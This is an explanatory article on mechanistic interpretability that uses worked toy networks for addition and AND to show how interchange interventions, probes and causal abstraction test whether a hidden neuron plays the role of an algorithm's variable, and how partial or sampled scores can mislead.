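# When a hidden neuron in a small network can be called a symbolic variable, and how a hypothesised algorithm can be found by chance

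## What does it mean to say that a hidden neuron is a variable of an algorithm?

Artificial neural networks learn tasks from examples. Training produces a long list of numbers, the network's weights, but no procedure that a person could simply read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, try to recover such a procedure. They often start by guessing an algorithm that would solve the task, with named intermediate steps, and then search the network for a part that carries out each step. If a hidden neuron seems to fit one of the steps, they may say that the neuron "is" the variable for that step.

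The claim that a hidden neuron is a variable of an algorithm can matter for safety. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) ask whether a symbolic algorithm can faithfully explain a neural network. They argue that such an algorithm may support guarantees about the network's future behaviour, and that without one there is reason to worry about whether the network is safe to trust.

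### A network and an algorithm for the same sum

A feed-forward network passes numbers from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to an output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple fixed function to the total. One popular function, ReLU, keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input, and a list of the activations of a group of hidden neurons is a hidden state. "Hidden" means only that the neuron sits between input and output. A researcher can read every activation exactly and overwrite it. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are correct, but ordinary training doesn't assign a meaning to any particular neuron.

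Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain their method with a network that adds three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. A person might add x and y first and then add z. They ask whether the network does the same, that is, whether some location inside it holds x + y.

To make the question testable, they write the person's method as a causal model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, together with a mechanism for each variable that produces its value from the values of others. For the sum, the mechanisms are:

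- S = x + y
- w = z
- output = S + w

Here S and w are the intermediate variables. Unlike the bare formula x + y + z, which contains no S, the causal model lets us intervene on a variable by discarding the mechanism that computes it and setting its value by hand. If the input is (1, 2, 3) but we fix S at 9, the output becomes 12.

The network's answers alone cannot show whether it works this way, because a network that added y and z first would give the same totals. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) note that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, since one can always add useless steps. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then tested several hypotheses about how it did so at each layer. Through layer 4, the model still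 held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it held only the total. In between, the hypothesis that it adds x and y first fitted better than the other two orders, but only partly. Pîslar and colleagues think this is because the model reads the numbers in order, so when it processes y it has access to x but not yet to z. Even for a sum this easy, then, how well a hypothesised algorithm describes the network depends on the layer.

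### One swap, step by step

Before testing anything, the researcher has to commit to an alignment: a proposed pairing of each variable of the algorithm with a part of the network, plus a rule for reading the variable's value from that part. In the adding network the alignment pairs S with a location L1 and w with a location L2. (One location per variable is a convenience of the example; training often spreads a variable over several neurons.)

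The test itself is an interchange intervention, or swap for short. It needs two inputs. The base input is the one that the network is processing when the swap happens, and the source input supplies the replacement value. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. The researcher

1. runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activation at L1;
2. runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but overwrites the activation at L1 with the recorded one;
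3. lets the rest of the network compute as usual and notes the output;
4. performs the same operation on the algorithm, and compares.

In the algorithm, S takes its value from the source, 4 + 5 = 9, while z keeps its base value of 3, so the predicted output is 9 + 3 = 12. Without a swap, the base would give 6 and the source 15. An output of 12 is informative because it is the correct sum for neither input. An output of 6 would mean that swapping the activation at L1 made no difference, and 15 would mean that L1 also carried the source's value of z.

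An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods with a track on locating variables, treats one such match as a piece of evidence, which is about the right weight to give it. This swap would also give 12 if L1 held y + z, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Such ambiguities are one reason the strict test requires agreement on all pairs of inputs.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it over every ordered pair of a base b and a source s:

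$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbb{1}\big[N(b,s) = A(b,s)\big]$$

P is the set of pairs, N(b, s) is the network's output after the swap, A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and the bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they differ. Three digits give 1,000 inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs, few enough for a computer to check them all. For larger input spaces, researchers usually draw a random sample of pairs. The swap is also called activation patching or resampling ablation.

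### Correlation, effect and role

"This neuron is x + y" can express three different claims. The first is that the neuron's activation correlates with x + y, so knowing the activation lets someone work out the sum or at least guess it better. The second is that changing the activation changes the output. The third is that the network computes the activation from x and y, and the later layers use it as the algorithm uses S, so replacing it with the value for a different x + y changes the output to the one the algorithm would compute from that sum. People easily confuse these claims, partly because "encodes" and "represents" can refer to all three.

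The standard tool for testing the correlation claim is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a variable from activations. As Harding describes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the researcher collects hidden states for many inputs, labels each with the true value of the variable, trains the probe on some of them and checks its predictions on the rest. The probe counts as successful if its average error on the unseen cases is low enough. The mutual information between the hidden state and the variable is the initial uncertainty about the variable minus the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. A probe's expected loss can never fall below that remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees that the hidden state carries information about the variable.

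However, that guarantee extends only to the hidden state. An appendix to the 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues contains a network that shows why. It has three hidden neurons and no ReLU. Neuron 1 computes x + y, neuron 2 computes x + y + z, and neuron 3 copies z. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is neuron 2's value. A probe on neuron 1 can recover x + y perfectly by copying the activation, even though neuron 1 has no effect on the output. Applying the swap from the previous example to each neuron in turn gives the following results.

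| Neuron | Computes | On (1, 2, 3) | On (4, 5, 6) | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + y | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | x + y + z | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | z | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Neither candidate for S gives 12. Neuron 1 holds x + y but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 affects the output, but it holds the total x + y + z. It still correlates with x + y, at about 0.82 if the digits are independent and equally likely, so showing that a neuron affects the output and correlates with x + y is not enough to identify it as the variable for x + y. Over the full million pairs, swapping neuron 1 agrees with the algorithm 6.7 per cent of the time, when base and source have the same x + y. Swapping neuron 2 agrees 10 per cent of the time, when they have the same z.

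If we change only the output weights, from 0, 1, 0 to 1, 0, 1, the network adds neuron 1 to neuron 3 and gives the same answers as before on all 1,000 inputs. But the swap on neuron 1 now gives 9 + 3 = 12, and it agrees with the algorithm on every other pair too. Neuron 1 therefore plays the role of S, which it did not do in the original network. A probe receives only the hidden state, which is the same in both networks, so no probe could tell them apart.

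Idle information may not be rare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. A probe's success can also be uninformative because the probe computes the target itself. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on how to read probe scores, repeats the point from information theory that no hidden state carries more information about a target than the input does. In the adding task, the input already fixes x + y, so if a hidden layer merely copied the three digits, a probe could do all the adding itself and report x + y without error.

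Probes and swaps also give different results in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and the model got about 88 per cent of test cases right. They then looked for where it held one intermediate quantity, the logical relation between the object noun phrases of the two sentences. Probes found the relation at nearly every location they tried. Subtracting the score of similar probes trained on randomly assigned labels, a standard correction for what a probe can learn by itself, did not change this result. Swaps identified only a few locations. I see no conflict between the two results, because the information may well have been present almost everywhere while the model relied on it in few places.

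Evidence that a neuron affects the output does not establish which variable it represents. Attribution methods give each neuron a number for how much it contributed to an output, and the same appendix applies one of them, integrated gradients, to a network that adds four numbers. One hidden neuron holds the sum of the first two and another holds the sum of the last two. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both neurons hold 7, feed the output of 14 with equal weight, and receive an attribution of 7, so their attributions don't distinguish them. Replacing a neuron's value with the one it takes on another input does. With (1, 1, 5, 2) as the source, swapping the first neuron lowers the output to 9, while swapping the second leaves it at 14. The appendix does not present this as a defect of integrated gradients. A single number per neuron cannot also show which inputs went into it.

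### Information, use and misrepresentation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long argued over when an inner state represents something, and Harding adapts their conditions to language models. The activations must carry information about the property in question, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a strict definition.

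A successful probe shows that information about a property is present. Showing that the model uses it takes an intervention that removes that information, leaves other information alone, and makes the output worse in the expected way. Harding illustrates the last condition with an example from a referee. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent and "are" at 1 per cent. If removing the information about singular and plural makes each 50 per cent likely, the model was using it. If the model switches to "was" instead, something else has gone wrong. Setting neuron 2 to zero in the adding network would also ruin the output, but it would fail the requirement to leave other information alone, because it would remove z along with x + y.

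A hidden state misrepresents a property only if it normally carries information about that property and, on this occasion, leads the later layers to proceed as if the property had the wrong value. A state that carries no information about the property doesn't represent it at all. In Harding's toy example, a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. One can test this explanation by pushing the activation towards "noun" and seeing whether the model becomes more likely to accept the sentence.

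In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues apply the same conditions to an intermediate variable. Their algorithm takes two pairs of objects, determines whether the members of each pair are the same, and checks whether the two verdicts agree. The variable for the second pair carries information about sameness, and the algorithm uses it. The variable can also misrepresent, since forcing it to "different" when the pair is two smiling faces makes the final answer wrong. They suggest that a part of a network inherits this content when it stands in the matching causal relations. In a small network that they built by hand, two hidden neurons compute the difference between the members of the second pair, one in each direction, with negative results set to zero. The two activations are equal exactly when the members are the same, so the variable is read by checking whether the activations are equal.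 In *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, Geiger builds a similar network in which a group of four neurons stands for each verdict, and it agrees with the algorithm on all 2,048 sampled swaps.

On this view, a successful swap is a misrepresentation that the researcher produces on purpose. In the altered adding network, neuron 1 holds 9 while the network processes 1 + 2 + 3, even though x + y is 3. The network outputs 12 instead of 6, which is exactly the error the algorithm predicts.

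Errors that arise without any tampering are harder to classify. Suppose a network follows the sameness algorithm except on one pair of different objects, which it handles as if they were the same. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents that pair. But the network would perfectly match a second algorithm that included the exception, and by that algorithm the response would not be an error. Geiger and colleagues conclude that talk of misrepresentation seems to require preferring some algorithms over others that may fit more accurately, perhaps because the preferred ones are simpler or because the larger system treats the odd response as a mistake to correct.

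Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Yetman agrees that carrying information is not enough, since a street map carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it without representing the ink, and so requires the state to play a causal part in behaviour related to the property. Yetman drops misrepresentation because accuracy alone does not explain success or failure. A map that gets only the highways right is good enough for a driver who keeps to them, and a driver with an accurate map can still go astray by holding the compass the wrong way round. The objection has some force against a general theory of representation, but it matters less for hidden neurons, because both sides require the network to use the information, and a swap already shows what happens when the neuron holds a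 false value.

So the dispute is about what evidence justifies going from "this neuron carries x + y", or "this neuron matters", to "this neuron does in the network what S does in the algorithm". Researchers usually draw this conclusion after trying many locations and keeping the one that fits best.

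## Why must the network and the algorithm agree on every swap?

Even the best-fitting location may be a poor match, so the search needs a standard for how good a match has to be. Under causal abstraction, the mathematical theory of when a simple model correctly describes a more detailed one, every swap must have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. A match therefore fails if only 15 of 16 swaps agree, which can seem pedantic because the last one might be noise. A network with two hidden neurons is small enough for us to run every swap and find out why one disagrees.

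### Two neurons that compute AND

The logical function AND takes two inputs, each true or false, and returns true only when both are true. A simple algorithm for AND copies the first input into an intermediate variable, V1, and the second into another, V2, then returns true if V1 and V2 are both true.

In their 2023 paper on finding alignments, Geiger and colleagues set this algorithm beside a network that codes true as 1 and false as 0. Its hidden neurons have no ReLU, and their weights are the sine and cosine of 20 degrees:

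$$H_1 = 0.940\,x_1 - 0.342\,x_2$$

$$H_2 = 0.342\,x_1 + 0.940\,x_2$$

The network outputs true if H1 + H2 exceeds 1.8, and false otherwise. It gets all four inputs right:

| Input | H1 | H2 | H1 + H2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.342 | 0.940 | 0.598 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.940 | 0.342 | 1.282 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.598 | 1.282 | 1.879 | true |

H1 depends mostly on the first input and H2 mostly on the second, so the obvious hypothesis is that H1 is V1 and H2 is V2. A probe would support this hypothesis, because H1 is above 0.5 exactly when the first input is true, and H2 is above 0.5 exactly when the second is.

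### Sixteen swaps, one failure

Swapping H1 means adding the source's H1 to the base's H2 and comparing the total with 1.8. Four sources and four bases give 16 cases. The paper works through only one; the table below is a new calculation from the paper's weights. The totals use unrounded weights, so the last digit may differ from totals calculated with the rounded values.

| | H2 from (0, 0) | H2 from (0, 1) | H2 from (1, 0) | H2 from (1, 1) |
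|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 from (0, 0) | 0.000, false | 0.940, false | 0.342, false | 1.282, false |
| H1 from (0, 1) | −0.342, false | 0.598, false | 0.000, false | 0.940, false |
| H1 from (1, 0) | 0.940, false | 1.879, true | 1.282, false | 2.221, true |
| H1 from (1, 1) | 0.598, false | 1.537, false (algorithm: true) | 0.940, false | 1.879, true |

The algorithm takes V1 from the row's first input and V2 from the column's second input, so it predicts true in four cells. The network outputs true in only three of them. When H1 comes from (1, 1) and H2 from (0, 1), the total is 1.537 and the output is false. Geiger and colleagues use this counterexample. The network and the algorithm agree in the other 15 cells, including the four on the diagonal, where source and base are the same, so the swap changes nothing.

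The table also covers swaps of H2, because taking H1 from one input and H2 from another gives the same state whichever neuron we overwrite.

To see why that one cell fails, write the source as (x1′, x2′) and the base as (x1, x2). After a swap of H1 the total is

$$0.940\,x_1' - 0.342\,x_2' + 0.342\,x_1 + 0.940\,x_2$$

The algorithm predicts true when x1′ and x2 are both 1, and the total is then 1.879 − 0.342x2′ + 0.342x1. In an ordinary run on (1, 1), the last two terms cancel. After a swap they may not, and the total drops below 1.8 exactly when the source's second input is 1 and the base's first input is 0. This failure is systematic. H1 carries some of the second input along with the first, and H2 offsets this in an ordinary run on (1, 1). Only one of the 16 combinations of base and source inputs reveals the problem.

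Whether this contamination matters depends on the next layer. If we lower the threshold from 1.8 to 1.5, the network still answers all four inputs correctly, but the total of 1.537 now exceeds the threshold and all 16 cells agree with the algorithm. The hidden neurons are as contaminated as before, but the contamination no longer affects the output, at least for the values in the table.

### The definition and its "for every"

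The exact relation between a network and an algorithm is called constructive abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it using an alignment that pairs each variable in the algorithm with a separate group of neurons. Neurons that match no variable go into a leftover group with no counterpart in the algorithm. Each variable has a function that reads its value from its group, and together these functions form a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. A second translation, ω, maps interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, so that overwriting a whole group of neurons with some hidden state becomes setting its variable to the value that state represents.

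Let N be the network and A the algorithm, and write a subscript for an intervention. A is a constructive abstraction of N under the alignment if

$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = A_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input x and every intervention i that has a translation. On the left, we intervene in the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate first and then carry out the matching intervention in the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same place. In the failing cell, the left side gives false and the right side true.

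The equation compares whole states, whereas IIA compares only outputs. This makes no difference for AND, because neither intermediate variable is used to compute the other. But if an algorithm used S to compute another intermediate variable T, the definition would require a swap at S's location to produce both the correct final output and a state at T's location that reads as the predicted value of T.

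*Causal Abstraction* constructs the reading functions from the inputs. If an input puts a group of neurons into a state, that state stands for whatever value the algorithm's variable has on the same input. In the AND network, 0.598 and 0.940 at H1 therefore stand for true, and 0 and −0.342 for false. The construction can fail before anyone runs a swap. In the adding network, the neuron that held x + y + z has the value 6 on both (1, 2, 3) and (3, 3, 0), but x + y is 3 on the first input and 6 on the second. No function can read both values from the same activation, so the relation fails for that alignment.

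Geiger and colleagues describe constructive abstraction as all-or-nothing, but they also define graded versions. How to interpret an average of 15/16 is a separate question. One graded version stays close to the strict definition by taking the largest discrepancy over all interventions instead of the average. If we count each cell as either a match or a mismatch, this measure gives the same bad score whether one cell fails or sixteen do.

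The network and the algorithm must agree on every swap because someone who says that H1 is V1 is claiming to know what the network will output when H1 changes, whatever the other input is. The algorithm makes no exception for cases where the source's second input was true and the base's first was false. Adding that exception would make the predictions correct, but V1 would then no longer be a copy of the first input.

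### A complete check is a proof

Here we can establish a claim about every case by experiment, which is usually hard, because there are only 16 cases and the network is deterministic. The same input with the same overwritten activations always gives the same output, so computing all 16 totals checks the claim completely. With the threshold at 1.5, the table proves that the algorithm abstracts the network on these inputs, and with the threshold at 1.8 it proves that this alignment fails.

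In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues prove a general version for an algorithm with one intermediate variable. If the swap succeeds for every ordered pair of examples in a dataset, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network on that dataset. The inputs match by design, and the reading function matches each hidden state to the right value, so the two can disagree only in the output after a swap, which swapping every ordered pair tests.

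*Causal Abstraction* exhaustively checks a hand-built network for the sameness task, with its one verdict per pair. Three shapes and four positions give 81 inputs. Swapping a single verdict takes a base and a source, which makes 6,561 combinations. Swapping both verdicts from different sources takes a base and two sources, which makes 531,441. The paper's accompanying code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

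For three digits, the million ordered pairs become a billion combinations when two variables can come from different sources. When Geiger and colleagues tested BERT on sentence pairs, they drew 1,000 examples from the dataset, which still gave a million ordered pairs for each location. They did not expect perfect agreement from a trained network, because training is approximate and BERT made mistakes on the task itself.

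A single failing swap refutes only the alignment under test. In the AND network, the reverse pairing, with H2 as the first input and H1 as the second, agrees in only 11 of the 16 cells, so no pairing of one neuron with one variable works. But rotating the hidden state by −20 degrees gives new coordinates that match the algorithm perfectly, so it would be wrong to conclude that the network doesn't keep its two inputs apart. Geiger and colleagues call that conclusion spurious because it came from the choice of coordinates.

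Researchers can check agreement across a whole set of interventions without running them all. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start with a list of candidate explanations and run only interventions for which the remaining candidates make different predictions. Each result eliminates some candidates. Once those left make the same predictions for every intervention in a stated set, they all agree with the real system on that set, provided that the correct explanation was on the original list. For a group of image classifiers, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

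The proviso matters a great deal because some networks bypass a unit that every candidate relies on. A certificate that covers interventions on that unit can then be invalid with no sign that it is. Twenty more random interventions refuted 69 per cent of such certificates but failed to refute the other 31 per cent.

### What a random sample can miss

When a complete check is too expensive, researchers sample. Suppose that a fraction f of all swaps fail and we draw n swaps at random, independently of one another. The chance that every one of them passes is

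$$(1-f)^n$$

In the AND network f is 1/16. Ten random swaps all pass with probability 0.52, so a researcher who tries ten is slightly more likely than not to see a perfect score. The probability falls to 0.28 for twenty swaps and 0.04 for fifty. Fifty random swaps can therefore still miss the failure, even though the complete table needs only about a third as many and always includes it.

We can also use the formula to bound the failure rate f when all n sampled swaps pass. Setting the probability of a clean run to 5 per cent and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. We can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Geiger's tutorial network passed all 2,048 of its sampled swaps, which puts the bound at about 0.15 per cent. That is a good result, but in an adding network with a million pairs, the same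 bound would allow almost 1,500 failures.

The failure rate also depends on how we draw the inputs, even if the network and the hypothesis stay the same. The figure of 1/16 assumes that all four input pairs are equally likely. If each input is true only one time in ten, the source is (1, 1) in 1 per cent of draws and the base is (0, 1) in 9 per cent, so the failing combination comes up in 0.09 per cent of swaps. A thousand random swaps would then all pass with probability 0.41.

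In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) objects that researchers typically run a few thousand swaps and report a single number without its uncertainty. For scores that count agreement and disagreement, exact binomial intervals give that uncertainty, and the 3/n rule is the special case with no disagreements. These intervals assume that the researcher fixed the number of swaps beforehand. A researcher who checks the results after 100, 500 and 1,000 swaps and stops when they look good can't claim the stated confidence. Asiaee proposes confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks and whenever they stop.

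Even a correct interval applies only to the swaps the researcher chose to sample from. One of Asiaee's experiments compares a network that classifies handwritten digits with a version that keeps 256 of the 512 neurons in a hidden layer. The two networks agree about 99 per cent of the time when each kept neuron is swapped with probability 0.1, but about 69 per cent of the time when the probability is 0.5. A paper could report either figure as the network's fidelity.

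Since one failure refutes the strict claim, it makes sense to look where failures are likely. For AND, the formula for the total shows that these are the swaps where the source's second input is true and the base's first input is false. For larger networks, Asiaee describes sampling suspicious swaps more often, then giving them less weight so that the average still estimates the original quantity. In the experiments, this was more useful for finding failures than for confirming scores that were already high.

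### What "every input" still leaves out

A complete table covers only activations that some input produces. In the AND network, H1 takes four values. When Geiger and colleagues set it to 1.34 while the network processes (0, 1), the output changes to true. But no input gives H1 that value, so the reading function doesn't assign it a meaning.

We could try to extend the function to such values by checking how they affect the output. With the threshold at 1.8, any H1 above 0.860 and up to 1.458 behaves as "true" for all four bases. Above 1.458, the network outputs true even for the base (1, 0), whose second input is false. Values up to 0.518 behave as "false". Values between 0.518 and 0.860 behave as neither, and this range includes 0.598, the value of H1 for the input (1, 1).

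*Causal Abstraction* leaves the reading function undefined for activation values that no input produces, which limits the test to swaps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses a similarly limited relation called "input-restricted" abstraction. The restriction is reasonable, because an algorithm with two truth values doesn't specify what should happen when H1 is 2. The test still includes states outside ordinary operation, such as H1 at 0.940 with H2 at 1.282, a combination in the table that no single input produces. But the restriction is a drawback for anyone who wants to control a network by pushing its activations up or down. The version with the threshold at 1.5 passes all 16 swaps, yet if we set H1 to 2, it outputs true on (0, 0).

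Swapping variables one at a time can also hide a failure. A different AND network, invented for this example, has three hidden neurons. A copies the first input, B copies the second, and C holds their sum. The network outputs true if A + B + 0.4C exceeds 2.2, which gives the correct answer for all four inputs. If we pair A with V1 and B with V2, all 16 swaps of A and all 16 swaps of B agree with the algorithm. But if the base is (0, 0) and we overwrite both A and B with 1, the algorithm predicts true while the network outputs false, because C is still 0 and the total is only 2. The network and the algorithm disagree in four of the 64 combinations of one base and two sources.

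Swapping a single neuron could not reveal this. Whenever such a swap made A and B both 1, one of the two values came from the base, so C was at least 1 and added the missing 0.4. C is a bypass, meaning that it carries information from the input to the output without passing through the neurons that the alignment pairs with variables. The two-neuron network has no bypass, so swapping both of its neurons at once produces only states that are already in its table. We can seldom assume that a large network has no bypass.

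Finally, the proof covers only the inputs in the table. If a researcher tested the original AND network, with threshold 1.8, on only (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), all nine swaps among these inputs would agree with the algorithm. The alignment would hold exactly on that set but fail once (1, 1) was added.

Testing on more inputs of the same kind may not help. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits, in which each digit's colour was tied to its size. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of this kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, 26 per cent of the classifiers' answers differed from those based on the digits' shapes. More pictures with the same link between colour and size could not have revealed this, because they would never have included the combinations that mattered.

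## What does a score below 100 per cent show?

Trained networks seldom agree with a hypothesised algorithm on every swap, so researchers usually have to interpret an IIA below 100 per cent. In the AND network, with its threshold at 1.8, swapping H1 gives the algorithm's answer in 15 of 16 cases, or 94 per cent. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because a neuron with no effect on the output would score 75 per cent.

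### Where the scale starts

The 75 per cent comes from the task. Swapping V1 in the algorithm replaces the base's first input with the source's, so the answer goes from x1 AND x2 to x1′ AND x2. These differ only when x2 is true and x1′ differs from x1. The base must then be (0, 1) or (1, 1), and two of the four sources have a different first input from each. Only four of the 16 swaps therefore predict a change. In the other 12, the algorithm predicts the base's own answer, so the network matches it even when a swap does nothing.

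H1 fails when the source is (1, 1) and the base is (0, 1). This is one of the four swaps for which the hypothesised algorithm predicts a change, so H1 gets three of the four right, while an inert neuron gets none. The table gives the same split for other locations tested as candidates for V1.

| Location tested as V1 | All 16 swaps | 4 that predict a change | 12 that predict no change |
|---|---|---|---|
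| Neuron with no effect | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Neuron holding the final answer | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| H2 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| H1 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Exact copy of the first input | 16 | 4 | 12 |

A neuron that held the network's final answer would get the same total score as an inert one. Swapping it always produces the source's answer, x1′ AND x2′, which is wrong whenever x1′ is true and the two second inputs differ. Three of its four errors occur where the output should have stayed the same, so if a paper reported only the swaps that predict a change, this neuron would look as good as H1. Researchers therefore need the score on those swaps, which tests whether the location has the effect it should, and the score on the rest, which tests whether it also carries information it shouldn't.

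H2 scores less than a neuron that does nothing, because swapping it often changes the output in the wrong way. We can rescale the scores so that the inert neuron gets zero, by subtracting its score from each one and dividing by the difference between a perfect score and the inert neuron's. H1 then gets (15 − 12)/(16 − 12), or 75 per cent, and H2 gets −25 per cent. *Causal scrubbing*, which describes a related method, uses a similar rescaled score, the percentage of loss recovered. Its appendix warns that this percentage can be negative or exceed 100 and is "not very meaningful as a fraction", though it helps in comparing hypotheses.

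The baseline score of an inert location also varies by task. In the adding network, an inert neuron matched the algorithm's output on only 6.7 per cent of swaps, because almost any change to x + y changes the total. In the sameness task with three shapes, four in nine swaps change whether one pair is the same, and therefore change the answer, so an inert location scores 56 per cent.

An inert neuron's overall score also varies within a task, depending on how often the inputs are true. If each input to the AND network is true one time in ten, the hypothesised algorithm predicts a change in output for only 1.8 per cent of swaps. An inert neuron then scores 98.2 per cent and H1 scores 99.9 per cent. On the swaps where a change is predicted, H1 scores 95 per cent and the inert neuron still scores zero.

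### What an average hides

A baseline makes a partial score easier to interpret, but the score is still an average. *Causal Abstraction* formalises this as approximate transformation, which requires choosing a measure of how similar two states of the algorithm are, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic that combines the similarities into one number. If that number exceeds a chosen cut-off, the algorithm counts as an approximate abstraction at that cut-off. IIA is the special case that compares only outputs and takes the mean.

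An example from the same paper shows how much a mean may differ from any particular case. One procedure adds two whole numbers and rounds the sum down to a multiple of ten. The other rounds each number down first and then adds. Their results differ by 4.5 on average, but in any one case the difference is either 0 or 10. It is 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits.

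The same thing can happen with IIA. Suppose that a neuron in one adding network behaves exactly like x + y except when the base's z is 7, when swapping it has no effect. It agrees with the algorithm on about 91 per cent of the million pairs. A neuron in a second network has the same score, but its failures are spread randomly across the pairs.

In the first network, the algorithm holds exactly on the 900 inputs where z is not 7. In the second, if the failures are independent, the largest set of inputs within which every swap succeeds will almost certainly have fewer than 50 members. Both networks score 91 per cent, so a researcher has to look at which bases and sources the failures involve to find out whether there is a large set of inputs on which the algorithm can be trusted.

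### An exact match on some of the inputs

In their 2021 study of BERT, Geiger and colleagues dealt with partial success by looking for such a set. They used Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference (MQNLI), a collection of sentence pairs built from templates. The sentences combine quantifiers such as "every" and "not every" with negation, adjectives and adverbs. An algorithm labels each pair by comparing matching words, then matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences. BERT got 88 per cent of the test cases right, while an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, got 46 per cent.

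Each hypothesis kept one intermediate variable from the labelling algorithm, such as the relation between the two object noun phrases. Geiger and colleagues used 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly. For each candidate location, they linked two examples if the swap succeeded in both directions, then searched for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network within that group.

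They also required the group to contain at least one "impactful" pair, one where the algorithm predicts a change of output. Without this rule, an inert neuron in the AND task would have an exact match on two of the four inputs, for example (0, 0) and (1, 0), because the algorithm predicts no change for any swap between them. With the rule, the inert neuron has no exact match, while H1 has one on three inputs.

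BERT's best result was for the object noun phrases, in the fourth layer above the adjective in the first sentence's object, where the match was exact on a group of 383 of the 1,000 examples. For the other 12 variables, the largest groups contained between 5.5 and 21.4 per cent of the examples. In the LSTM, no group exceeded 2.5 per cent, and the group for the object noun phrases contained seven examples.

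Geiger and colleagues also tried rival algorithms whose variable left out one or two of the four words in the object noun phrases, or added one word from elsewhere. These matched on 8.8 to 37.2 per cent of the examples. Every rival did worse than the original, but the closest, which added the subject noun of the first sentence, matched on only 11 fewer examples, a slim margin for deciding what the location represents.

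The comparisons here are with another network and other hypotheses, not with chance. A chance level would be useful, because a large group can arise even at a location that has little effect on the output. The relation between two noun phrases in MQNLI has four possible values: they mean the same, the first entails the second, the second entails the first, or they are unrelated. At least 250 of any 1,000 examples must therefore share a value. The hypothesis predicts that swaps among those examples won't change the output, so a location with no effect on the output would pass them all. The rule about impactful pairs excludes that location, but it would admit one that had the right effect on a single pair. A group of 383 contains about 73,000 pairs, so it would help to know how many were impactful.

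The LSTM's groups are tiny, which suggests that large groups do not arise automatically. This is the better evidence that BERT has learned some of this structure. Both networks were also trained on extra examples that gave the correct relation for every pair of matching phrases. Without these examples, BERT's accuracy fell to about 55 per cent. It is therefore not very surprising that BERT represents the relation between noun phrases somewhere, although the same training did not produce a comparable match in the LSTM.

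Another difficulty is that the results of the swaps determine which examples belong to the group. Knowing that the algorithm holds on these 383 examples doesn't let us predict whether it will hold on a new input, unless someone finds out what the examples have in common and can give a rule such as "the algorithm holds unless z is 7".

### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues think the search for an exact group is too rigid, since a single failed swap counts as total failure. They are also dissatisfied with an average alone, and ask whether a 70 per cent success rate means the analysis is mostly right or could be completely misleading. They propose combining several algorithms and choosing which one applies based on the input.

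They illustrate this with the sum of three numbers. A combined algorithm might add x and y first when x is at most 3, add y and z first when x is 4 to 6, and add all three at once when x is larger. They call the last option the trivial model. Its only intermediate variable is the final answer, so it doesn't show how the network reaches that answer.

Assigning every input to the trivial model would give perfect agreement but explain nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both faithfulness, which is the IIA, and strength, which is the share of inputs assigned to an algorithm that specifies the intermediate steps. Raising one tends to lower the other.

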